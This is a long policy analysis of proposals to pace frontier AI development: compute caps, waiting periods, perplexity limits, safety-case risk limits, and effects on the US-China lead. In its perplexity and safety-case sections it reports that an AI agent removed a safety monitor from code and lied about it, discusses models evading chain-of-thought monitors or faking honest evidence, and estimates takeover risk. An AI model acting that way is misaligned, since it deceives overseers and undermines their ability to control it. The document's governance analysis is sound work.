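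Combining a compute cap with a waiting period makes sense because they slow progress at different times. A cap takes chips away from research on the day it starts. A waiting period has little effect while new models are only slightly better research assistants than old ones, and a larger effect when each new model brings a large gain. The AI Futures Project expects its nine-month rule to allow faster progress than its compute limits at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones, where the group most wants the extra time.

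The designs also require different records. Auditors have to sort all of a company's computing work into categories to enforce a cap, whereas a waiting period only requires them to know what the newest models are doing. That is less work, but the judgements can be just as difficult.

Lifland and Dean distinguish a waiting period that applies only inside the company from a uniform one, which would also delay the public release. A uniform wait would make it harder for a company to get around the rule through an outside firm, as it might under a compute cap. But it would also withhold a better model from hospitals and software firms not involved in AI research, the kind of side effect targeted pacing is supposed to avoid.

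### What counts as a new model

Amodei's rule covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities". While training a model, a company saves many versions of it, called checkpoints, and it often continues training after people have started using the model. A rule that covered only named models would let a company use an almost finished checkpoint for research and call the final version a new model a month later.

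Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), written almost three weeks before Amodei's essay, proposes a more precise rule. For each checkpoint it wanted to use, a company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. For a fixed number of days after that, the company could use the checkpoint internally only for safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. Any change to the weights produces a different hash, so the company could not submit an early version's hash and then use a better version.

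The company could keep training the checkpoint while it waited. Wang considered banning this too, but decided against it because a ban would encourage companies to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate during the ban, and companies could use them all at once when it ended.

A company might also try to stay below the threshold by improving its models in small steps. Suppose a model counts as significantly more capable if it gains 10 points on some index, and the company makes three updates of 4 points each. If the auditor compares each update with the one before, none of them has to wait. Wang would compare each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so the third update would be 12 points ahead and would have to wait. She would also set a minimum capability level to avoid covering many harmless models, and would penalise a developer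 that wrongly claimed a model was exempt.

Frequent releases could cause a further problem. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If each had finished training shortly before its release, a 60-day wait would have kept all four out of research at the same time. Google would then have had to use a model several versions old, a larger setback than being one version behind.

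Some urgent cases need an exception. If a model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained a corrected one that could stop it, a 90-day wait could prolong the damage. Wang would let the auditor approve one named checkpoint for that incident only, and a standards body would then confirm or cancel the approval.

She also gives a reason to lengthen the wait over time. Some faults appear only when many copies of a model work together, or when a model works on a long task or remembers earlier ones. Short tests can miss these faults, and she expects more capable models to have more of them.

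### What counts as AI research

Someone has to decide whether a given use of a new model is AI research under both Amodei's plan and the AI Futures Project's. Writing a new training algorithm clearly is, and answering a customer's tax question is not. But suppose a new model spends its first week repairing the software that schedules training runs, which closes a security hole and also lets the company run more experiments. Under Anthropic's rule, whether this counts as AI research depends on whether the company calls it security work.

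The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make such decisions with practice. It would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. It also suggests adding its proposed minimum share of compute for published safety research, and banning safety research on the remaining compute. Wang's rule avoids most of the problem by blocking every internal use except safety testing. Auditors then need to recognise only safety testing, but employees who do no AI research, such as lawyers and accountants, also have to wait for the new model.

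The exemption for safety work is risky because alignment research shapes the goals of the next model, so a model with the wrong goals could do some of the most damage there. Anthropic's rule lets the newest and least tested model do this work from the first day. However, people cannot find out what a new model is like without using it, and a stronger model may be better at finding faults in itself and other models. Wang's rule is stricter, because it permits tests of the new model but would not let the model do safety research itself until the wait was over.

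### Objections from both sides

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, by the mathematician Häggström (2026), says that the 14-day offer nearly left him speechless. He assumes that AI would need six more generations to escape human control and that all progress stops during each wait. Anthropic's rule would then delay that escape by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Both assumptions favour Anthropic, and his figure is more than twice the 37 days that Gould and Bostock find. He also criticises Amodei for asking for a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days while refusing to adopt one unless competitors do. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should delay doing so in any way it can, whatever its competitors do.

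The AI Futures Project is more supportive of the idea but also wants a longer wait. Lifland calls 60 to 90 days a good first step and the 14-day trial useful practice. But his group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore probably an agreement with China. The group would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate.

Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's legislation but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written before Amodei's second essay, he says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies build it in 2027. If he is right, a delay of a few months would help only a little.

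Critics in the industry make nearly the opposite complaint. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who calls Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He points out that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the leading companies, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules and keep others out.

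His worry about officials applies more to Amodei's other proposals than to a fixed wait. If the law sets a 60-day wait for every frontier company, officials have little room to favour one. They would have more room if the agency could extend the wait substantially, especially for a single company. They could also favour a company when deciding which models are "significantly" more capable. Congress could limit this by setting a maximum wait or requiring the same wait for every company, but the agency would then be less able to respond to a model that looked dangerous.

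Whether the rule protects the leading companies depends on how the law defines a new model. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, after an $81 billion share offering, can easily afford government tests, embedded evaluators and a 60-to-90-day wait, while a company trying to reach the frontier would bear the same costs with much less money. That is probably right about the tests and evaluators. It is right about the wait if the law compares each model with the developer's own previous one, as Wang proposes, because a company that is catching up would have to wait at every step. If the law covered only models that were better than anything else in the industry, a company in second place could use its new models at once and catch up while the leader waited.

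## Ceilings that rise with safety: perplexity limits and safety cases

Compute caps and waiting periods restrict what a company puts into its research, while two other designs restrict what the research produces. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how capable a model may become, and raise the limit only as they get better at monitoring their models. Under a safety-case regime, outside assessors would estimate how much risk a company's work creates, and the company would have to keep that risk below a maximum. Both designs let a company use as many chips and as much AI as it likes until it reaches the limit.

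### What perplexity measures

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. *Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* gives the usual formula for a text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁, …, *wᵢ*₋₁))

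Here *P* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that assigned a probability of 1 to every correct token would score 1.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 90, 50, 20 and 30 percent. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.11, −0.69, −1.61 and −1.20, which average −0.90. The model's log-perplexity is therefore 0.90, and its perplexity is e^0.90, or about 2.5. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the log-perplexity, which they also call cross-entropy loss.

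### OpenAI's figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use this measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He began by publishing OpenAI's scores, although companies normally keep such scores secret. OpenAI measured them on parts of its internal code that it had kept out of training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The perplexities in the third column follow from the published log-perplexities if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

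| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Major gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

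The scores are close together, but small differences seem to matter. GPT-4 was 0.08 better than GPT-3.5, and the lower end of the next window is 0.08 below the score of the model that solved the mathematical problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models such problems for more than a year. After it switched to the 0.76 model, answers to long-standing questions came one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could produce a similar rush of results "as soon as 2027".

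OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026 than before. Pachocki attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. If he is right, a limit on automated research alone would not have covered most of the acceleration at OpenAI, while a limit on perplexity would have applied whatever the cause.

He prefers perplexity to benchmarks partly because benchmarks stop being useful over time, whereas perplexity puts GPT-3.5 and the models of 2026 on one scale. He also thinks that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence, and that techniques such as reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) mostly elicit it. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone because it also reflects gains in compute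 efficiency.

### A limit without a number

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a concrete standard. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs that it plans to do something harmful. These monitors depend on the model writing down what it is really doing. Pachocki expects today's methods of checking alignment to get worse as models notice more often that they are being tested. The Vanguard USA mentions that in October OpenAI disclosed that one of its GPT-6 Astra agents had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

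On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in a post called "People must remain in control of the future". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor the models. They also want to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, because even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control. They would relax this limit as safety measures improve and people become more capable.

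Nobody has said where the first threshold should be. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a limit nor a date. His figures suggest a log-perplexity of about 0.70, just before the window where he expects major new capabilities, though this is an inference. The monitoring standard is also undecided. It could require, for instance, that monitors catch 99 percent (an invented figure) of the sabotage attempts that testers plant among an agent's ordinary work. Without both numbers, two companies could sign the same agreement and expect to stop at very different points. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the idea.

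Even if the limit were a specific number, nobody could say which danger it prevents. Pachocki does not know what capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and he admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. This uncertainty makes any particular limit somewhat arbitrary, but it is also the best argument for having one, since tests for hacking or biological weapons can only find dangers that somebody thought to test for.

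### What perplexity misses

The biggest gap in a perplexity limit is that it misses progress made after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Its progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could still have built nearly all of its models through GPT-5.2.

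A perplexity limit today would leave the same gap. A company at the limit could use all its chips and research agents for reinforcement learning, and its models would keep improving while their perplexity stayed the same. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover this, but he does not specify them. They would probably include benchmarks, which have the problems he wants to avoid.

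Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose a model's log-probabilities for a file add up to −900. The log-perplexity is 0.90 if the tokeniser splits the file into 1,000 tokens, but 1.00 if it splits the file into 900 longer ones, even though the model predicts the file equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that its graph may not correct for the change. If it does not, the flat years may hide some progress in pretraining.

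Perplexity also depends on the test text. A model trained on a lot of code will do well on OpenAI's internal code, and a model trained on more novels or medical papers will do worse without necessarily being less able. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built the Paloma benchmark, which measures perplexity on 546 kinds of English text and code, because a score on one kind may not carry over to others. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text.

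A limit would also give companies a new reason to distort the score. Developers now want low perplexity, but under a limit they would want high perplexity on the official test without making the model less useful. If the test consisted of code, a company could leave much of the code out of pretraining and teach it to the model afterwards. A broad, secret test would make this harder, but every company would have to trust whoever kept it. Evaluators could also measure perplexity again after the later stages of training, although those stages often make a model worse at predicting text.

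PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low perplexity score does not prove that a model's answers are accurate. That is a good reason not to choose a medical chatbot by its perplexity, but it matters less for a limit, which only needs the score to rise and fall roughly with capability. Microsoft's AI chief complains that companies' scores are not directly comparable, which is a more serious objection because companies would share the limit.

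Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around, and hopes other companies will publish theirs. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to do so even if nobody can compare the numbers between companies yet, because the trend within one company would show whether its pretraining was speeding up. He adds that Anthropic prefers tests of capabilities but has not named a concrete alternative metric. Publishing perplexity would be useful even if no limit followed, and would burden a company much less than stopping a training run.

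### How a risk limit would work

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system or activity stays below a stated level. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month for safety and security work, and later said the pause had a "real competitive cost". Pachocki had argued in *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September, that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that the essay came three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On the same day, the company reported that its research organisation used 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work.

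A safety case for training a model is harder to make than one for releasing a finished model, because the model does not exist yet. The company would have to base its case on smaller models, forecasts, and the controls around the training run.

The AI Futures Project described a broader version in August 2026, in which the safety case covers everything a company does. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to each frontier company as an employee has. Before each period, every assessor would estimate the chance that each company's work during that period leads to an irreversible catastrophe. They have to estimate this in advance because nobody can learn from a catastrophe that ends human control. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay under a limit.

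They would also need to agree on what counts as an AI takeover. The project's candidate signs include early ones, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, and late ones, such as a billion deaths. Governments might no longer be able to act by the time a late sign appeared, so the early signs are better, but they are also vaguer and harder to agree on.

### Checking the one percent

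The AI Futures Project illustrates the limit with a transition that starts with the Automated Coder and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, the transition takes 1.5 years and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible takeover. The risk limit lowers that chance to about 40 percent, which the project says is an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month with three frontier companies.

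The arithmetic is about right. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries an independent 1 percent risk, the chance of no takeover is 0.99^54, or 58 percent, so the total risk is 42 percent. A total of exactly 40 percent would require a risk of 0.94 percent per company per month. The 75 percent risk at full speed corresponds to about 2.5 percent, so under the limit, each company would have to cut its monthly risk by about 60 percent.

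However, the calculation assumes the transition takes 18 months, as it would at full speed, and the limit is supposed to slow the transition down. If the transition took 30 months and each company used its full 1 percent every month, the total risk would be 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, the government would have to lower the monthly limit to about 0.57 percent. A monthly limit therefore allows more total risk if the dangerous period lasts longer or a fourth company joins. A fixed total for all companies would avoid this, but the government would have to divide it among them without knowing how long the period would last.

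The companies' risks are also unlikely to be independent, because the companies use similar methods and may miss the same faults. In the extreme case where all three always fail together, a 1 percent monthly risk would add up to only about 17 percent over 18 months.

The starting estimate matters even more, because two informed estimates can both sound alarming and still lead to very different amounts of slowing. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of a takeover at about 50 percent if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Spread over the same 54 company-months, his estimate is about 1.3 percent a month. A limit of 1 percent a month would require only a small change from full speed, although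 the danger would still be enormous.

The AI Futures Project calls its own limit of 1 percent risk per month "enormously high". It compares the limit with the US aviation rule that allows at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. A 1 percent monthly risk is about one in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse. Even so, the group thinks companies might find 1 percent extremely difficult to achieve while AI changes so quickly. The limit would have to be higher in the later months, because the early stages probably carry less risk than the average.

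### What the limit would reward

A company can lower its risk without slowing down. Suppose it catches a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals. A compute cap would make the company do less research but let it keep using the faulty model. A risk limit would give it a strong reason to withdraw that model until it had fixed the problem. It would also give the company a reason to limit how much information AI agents share, pay for more monitoring, and name a person with the authority to shut a model down.

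Safer methods are often less efficient, so a company that adopts them alone falls behind. The AI Futures Project gives the example of safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. If all companies had to meet the same limit, they would have a reason to switch together. A compute cap instead favours the most efficient method, because it makes every chip available for research more valuable.

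A risk limit would also put more of the added time in the later stages than a constant compute cap does, because companies could move quickly through the safer early stages and then spend longer with capable models.

### Where the estimates could fail

All of this depends on roughly accurate estimates, which nobody has shown that assessors can produce. The METR risk report that the AI Futures Project cites as a precedent contains no numerical estimate of risk. Suppose assessors think there is a 20 percent chance that a model is hiding harmful goals. To lower that estimate to 1 percent, they would need evidence about 25 times as likely to come from an honest model as from a deceptive one, but a deceptive model would try to produce the same evidence.

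Companies would press the assessors for lower numbers, and a company with an estimated risk of 1.1 percent would have a strong reason to question their methods. The AI Futures Project worries that a weak regime could crowd out rules that are harder to game. It also thinks the estimates would leave out some harms, such as a less careful developer stealing a model, and would do little to reward safety research that helps only after several years.

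Officials could misuse the regime as well. A government that disliked a company could appoint assessors who would give it worse estimates, and the company could hardly prove bias in a judgement about something that has never happened. A compute cap is harder to misuse in this way because auditors can count the chips.

### Limiting inputs or limiting risk

Amodei prefers limits based on capability and safety to limits on inputs. In a passage Lifland quotes, he favours blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He also wants the government to be able to stop commercial releases, internal use and frontier training that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public". This power would be broader than the one in the FRONTIER Act, which could be used only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk. A well-defined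 administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own. But he thinks no process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, and he would rather cap compute.

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, the AI Futures Project published a longer argument against his approach, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). Westover considers a regime in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it fails. He argues that even if a perfect test could determine whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm, blocking only the dangerous deployments would be a mistake. Someone could steal the model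 or the recipe for it while the company held it back. Companies would also have a reason to release fewer models and run fewer risky tests, so the public might underestimate AI's capabilities.

He also worries that rivals will find it hard to believe a promise to stop when the danger arrives, whereas they can see what a company gives up by slowing down now. Another of his concerns is that if the stopping point came suddenly, there might be too little time to negotiate with other countries.

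Real assessors would do worse than the perfect machine. Westover says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects auditors with a lot of money at stake around them to approve dangerous models on weak arguments, and companies to carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". He also lists the opposite danger, that the regime might stop development for too long and let an adversary get ahead.

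These two fears are compatible. If nobody can make a valid safety case for a dangerous model, strict assessors would impose a pause and lenient ones would impose no limit. The pace of AI would then depend mainly on who the assessors were. A compute cap or a waiting period has a less extreme effect, and companies can plan for it.

Some of Westover's objections do not apply to the August proposal, which assesses all of a company's operations instead of single deployments. In August the AI Futures Project called a risk limit its best guess at the ideal regime, if governments had time to prepare it. Westover wants to limit inputs first, for example by barring models less than six months old from AI research, and to develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime. He thinks the Hugging Face breach and recent security failures already show that full speed is unsafe, so a government does not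 need a precise risk estimate to begin.

The disagreement with Amodei is largely about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this as a belief in operational excellence combined with moderate caution. If Amodei is right, a careful company could make a sound safety case, and a compute cap would hold it back needlessly. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, which would make any safety case a company made next year unsound. Westover's order seems safer, given how little anyone can yet prove about a capable model's goals, but it would stop some harmless research along with the dangerous work.

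Either approach would need the kind of verified compute records that Larsen and Dean propose. Without them, a company could use undeclared chips to train a model past a perplexity limit and submit a weaker one for testing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors need such records to check many safeguards as well as limits on inputs.

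## Limits across borders: an international project and the effect on China

A single country could cap compute, impose a waiting period or require safety cases. But companies elsewhere could continue the same dangerous research, so some researchers want an international body to control it. If other countries refuse, the United States could still limit its own companies, though it would lose some of its lead over China.

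### A monopoly on the riskiest training

Proposals for an international AI project usually put it in charge of all frontier training, often defined as any training run above a certain amount of compute. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* objects that this would block the most helpful AI along with the most dangerous. It proposes giving the project a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a compute threshold and also aim at certain abilities. The main one is the ability to "meaningfully automate" AI research, including machine-learning engineering and chip design, because Forethought expects extremely fast progress once AI can do all of this research. The others concern potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. A company could still train a very large cancer-screening model on its own.

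The rule could take two forms. In the stricter one, a company needs permission for every training run above the compute threshold. The project grants permission to companies it trusts, if they accept oversight and agree not to try to improve the automation of AI research. In the looser one, companies don't need permission, but training a model above the threshold that meaningfully improves this automation is illegal. Forethought considers the looser form riskier, presumably because the project might discover a forbidden model only after it exists.

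Few companies can afford training runs of this size, so the project could monitor each company closely. It could test models at regular intervals during training or place supervisors inside the company. Forethought expects little cheating, because companies could make large profits from permitted AI, and those caught cheating could lose the right to train models or their staff could go to prison.

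Governments would also pay for AI that helps people cope with rapid change, for example by forecasting, analysing policy or finding deals that benefit both sides. They could offer grants and prizes, promise in advance to buy such systems, or have the project build them.

Forethought sees several advantages in targeted limits over a ban on all frontier training. Better forecasting and advice would help officials keep up with AI for longer. Companies would accept the limits more readily because they could continue advanced research and sell the results. Countries outside the project would also get many of the benefits, so they would have less reason to build rival industries and more to lose by breaking the arrangement. Some permitted AI would be useful even in an adversary's hands, such as a system that finds treaties both sides prefer.

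The main objection is that a general model's research ability may not be separable from its other abilities. A reader of the proposal asked how anyone could clearly define AI that does AI research. Forethought's answer is that fraud is illegal even though no law can list every kind of it. But most businesses can avoid fraud without giving up their main product, whereas AI companies earn much of their money from models that write software. ChinaTalk points out that AI research is mostly software work, so a model that codes by itself can help build its successor. A company training a better coding model would therefore be improving research automation, whatever its stated aim.

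A strict reading of the rule would therefore cover nearly every frontier model and turn it into the ban it was meant to replace, while a loose reading would allow most of the dangerous models. Forethought also worries that outsiders could turn a permitted model into a forbidden one by training it further. The proposal is unfinished, and its author does not plan to continue it. It gives no compute threshold and no test for "meaningfully". A waiting period avoids having to divide models by their abilities, because it lets the same model write software for customers while keeping it out of its developer's research. But it is harder to check in another country, because inspectors have to find out what people use the model for.

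### How far behind China is

The effect of US-only limits depends first on the size of the US lead. Epoch AI compared models released up to December 2025 on its capabilities index and found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the US, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow US work. The second figure starts from an Institute for Progress estimate that the top US companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the US a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that copying from US models reduces this lead by about six and a half months.

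The compute ratio is uncertain. In its pacing plan, the Institute for Progress puts the US compute advantage at about 10 times and the lead at about 8 months. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, and a ratio of 16 gives a lead of 13 months, then a ratio of 10 gives 13 × ln(10)/ln(16), or about 10.8 months. The United States would have about two months less to spare than under ChinaTalk's figure.

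Other estimates of the lead are mostly similar. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives three to six months, and cites an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft that the gap could almost double without copying. But Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index suggests Chinese models have largely erased the US advantage in quality. Release dates probably make the lead look smaller than it is, because US companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add about two months to account for this.

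| Source | US lead | Without help from US work |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | 6 to 7 months | 13 to 14 months behind |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 months | About a year to catch up if the US halted |
| Institute for Progress | About 8 months | About 7 months more if copying from US models stopped |
| Hindustan Times | 3 to 6 months | Almost double |

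These estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk relies on both Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress, and the latter's figure of seven extra months comes from an industry source. But in all of them, following US work saves China roughly as much time as the whole remaining gap.

The AI Futures Project's two figures are consistent because they measure different gaps, which the blogger scaling01 distinguishes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking gap, here four to eight months, is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. If the leader stops, the forward-looking gap may be longer than the backward-looking one, because the follower loses a source of help.

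### How a follower keeps up

ChinaTalk calls this help "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. The best-documented form is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that Anthropic had reported three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million distillation interactions. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months.

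Distillation is attractive because it replaces some of the most expensive training. US companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques. A Chinese company can skip much of the trial and error and train its model directly on the successful answers. Hindustan Times describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese company has made these gains, others can distil from its model.

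A follower also benefits from knowing what works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. According to ChinaTalk, datasets and training environments also often become far cheaper a few months after the leading companies first buy them.

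Theft would be the fastest route. The Institute for Progress thinks AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced state hackers from stealing model weights.

US companies are trying to close the first of these routes. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which Chinese resellers provide access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. The defences hide a model's reasoning better than its actions. When Claude edits files or runs tests on a developer's computer, the developer can see each step, and a distiller can copy it.

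### What a US limit would do to the lead

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of US policy. The first restricts the inputs to research, such as with a compute cap, or how companies do the research, such as with a waiting period. ChinaTalk expects this kind to make the US lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it. The second lets companies keep building at full speed but makes them wait longer before releasing each new model to the public.

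The first result depends on what happens to drafting when the leader slows down. The common fear is that China would carry on at its present speed. A rough model shows how much this assumption matters. It measures capability in months of progress at today's US pace and uses a lead of 6.5 months, or 13 without following. Drafting then closes half of the gap that would otherwise exist. If the US slowed down and drafting still closed half of the gap, China would slow down too, though by less. The table shows how long each limit could last before China drew level:

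| US pace under the limit | China keeps its present speed | Drafting still closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 26 months | 52 months |
| Half | 13 months | 26 months |
| Zero | 6.5 months | 13 months |

After a year at half speed, the US would lead by about half a month if China kept its present speed, and by three and a half months if drafting still closed half the gap. The 13 months in the bottom row are close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year. The model assumes that Chinese compute keeps growing at its usual rate relative to US compute, and that progress is otherwise steady.

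Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent compute cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. That is nearly twice China's present lag but slightly less than its lag without drafting, so the US might or might not keep its lead under the cap. The delay of 3.5 to 5 months from a 60-to-90-day waiting period would leave the US with some of its lead whichever lag applies.

Holding back releases works differently, because Chinese companies learn mainly from models they can use. If distillation and similar methods speed China up by six months, and US companies release each model six months later, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true gap to stay about the same or widen. The public gap could look smaller for a while, since the comparison would leave out the newest US models, and politicians might conclude that China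 was catching up.

Under a waiting period that applies only inside companies, Anthropic could release a model on the day it finished training but could not use it for AI research for two or three months. A Chinese company, however, could start distilling the model as soon as it was released. Delaying the public release too would prevent this, but customers would have to wait.

### The case that limits would still cost the lead

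80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as arguing that "every month counts" with a lead of only six to nine months. Anthropic supports pacing but warns of a future in which China overtakes the United States, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI, and the best models automate repression.

Giving up a lead is most dangerous close to full automation, which is also when supporters of pacing want most of the extra time for safety. The table assumes steady progress, but if a Chinese company automated its research while US companies were holding back, its progress could accelerate before the US government reacted.

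The average gap may also overstate the US lead in the skills that matter for AI research. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest to the US in coding by AI agents. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from the Chinese company MiniMax, which concentrated on this skill. A later Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges targeted software engineering and long tasks.

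China could also pool its chips. *Why America wins*, an older analysis from the AI Futures Project, pointed out that what matters is how much compute goes to one project. At the time, China had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, but DeepSeek had barely 1 percent and OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent. In the group's scenario, China put 10 percent into a single national project. If the US now has 10 to 16 times as much compute as China, pooling would help China less than it would have then, though China could match a US company much more easily if that company were under a 15 percent cap.

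The AI Futures Project replies that the US could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. US intelligence would have to notice in time, and a secret national project would be harder to follow than companies that publish their models. Restarting also takes time, because a large training run can last for months.

Security makes the comparison less clear. If China can steal the weights of the best US model, going faster also gives China a better model to steal. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while companies improve their security could leave the US with a larger lead once models become superhuman.

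Qian disputes some other reasons to expect China to catch up. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at US institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. China's advantage in data is also doubtful, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content and Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with each other. Qian's larger complaint is that officials in Washington want a bigger lead before they slow down but never say how big.

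Distillation may also limit how far Chinese AI can advance. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese newspaper's paraphrase, he thinks copying Claude can keep closing the gap but makes it difficult to surpass the leader. If other Chinese companies followed his example, they might fall further behind at first, but a US slowdown would then slow them less.

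A limit that delays US progress by a few months would probably leave the US ahead. Unless China also accepts limits, a delay of a year or more would be risky, because keeping the lead would depend on China's progress continuing to rely on US advances and on the US restarting quickly.

### How a narrow agreement could be checked

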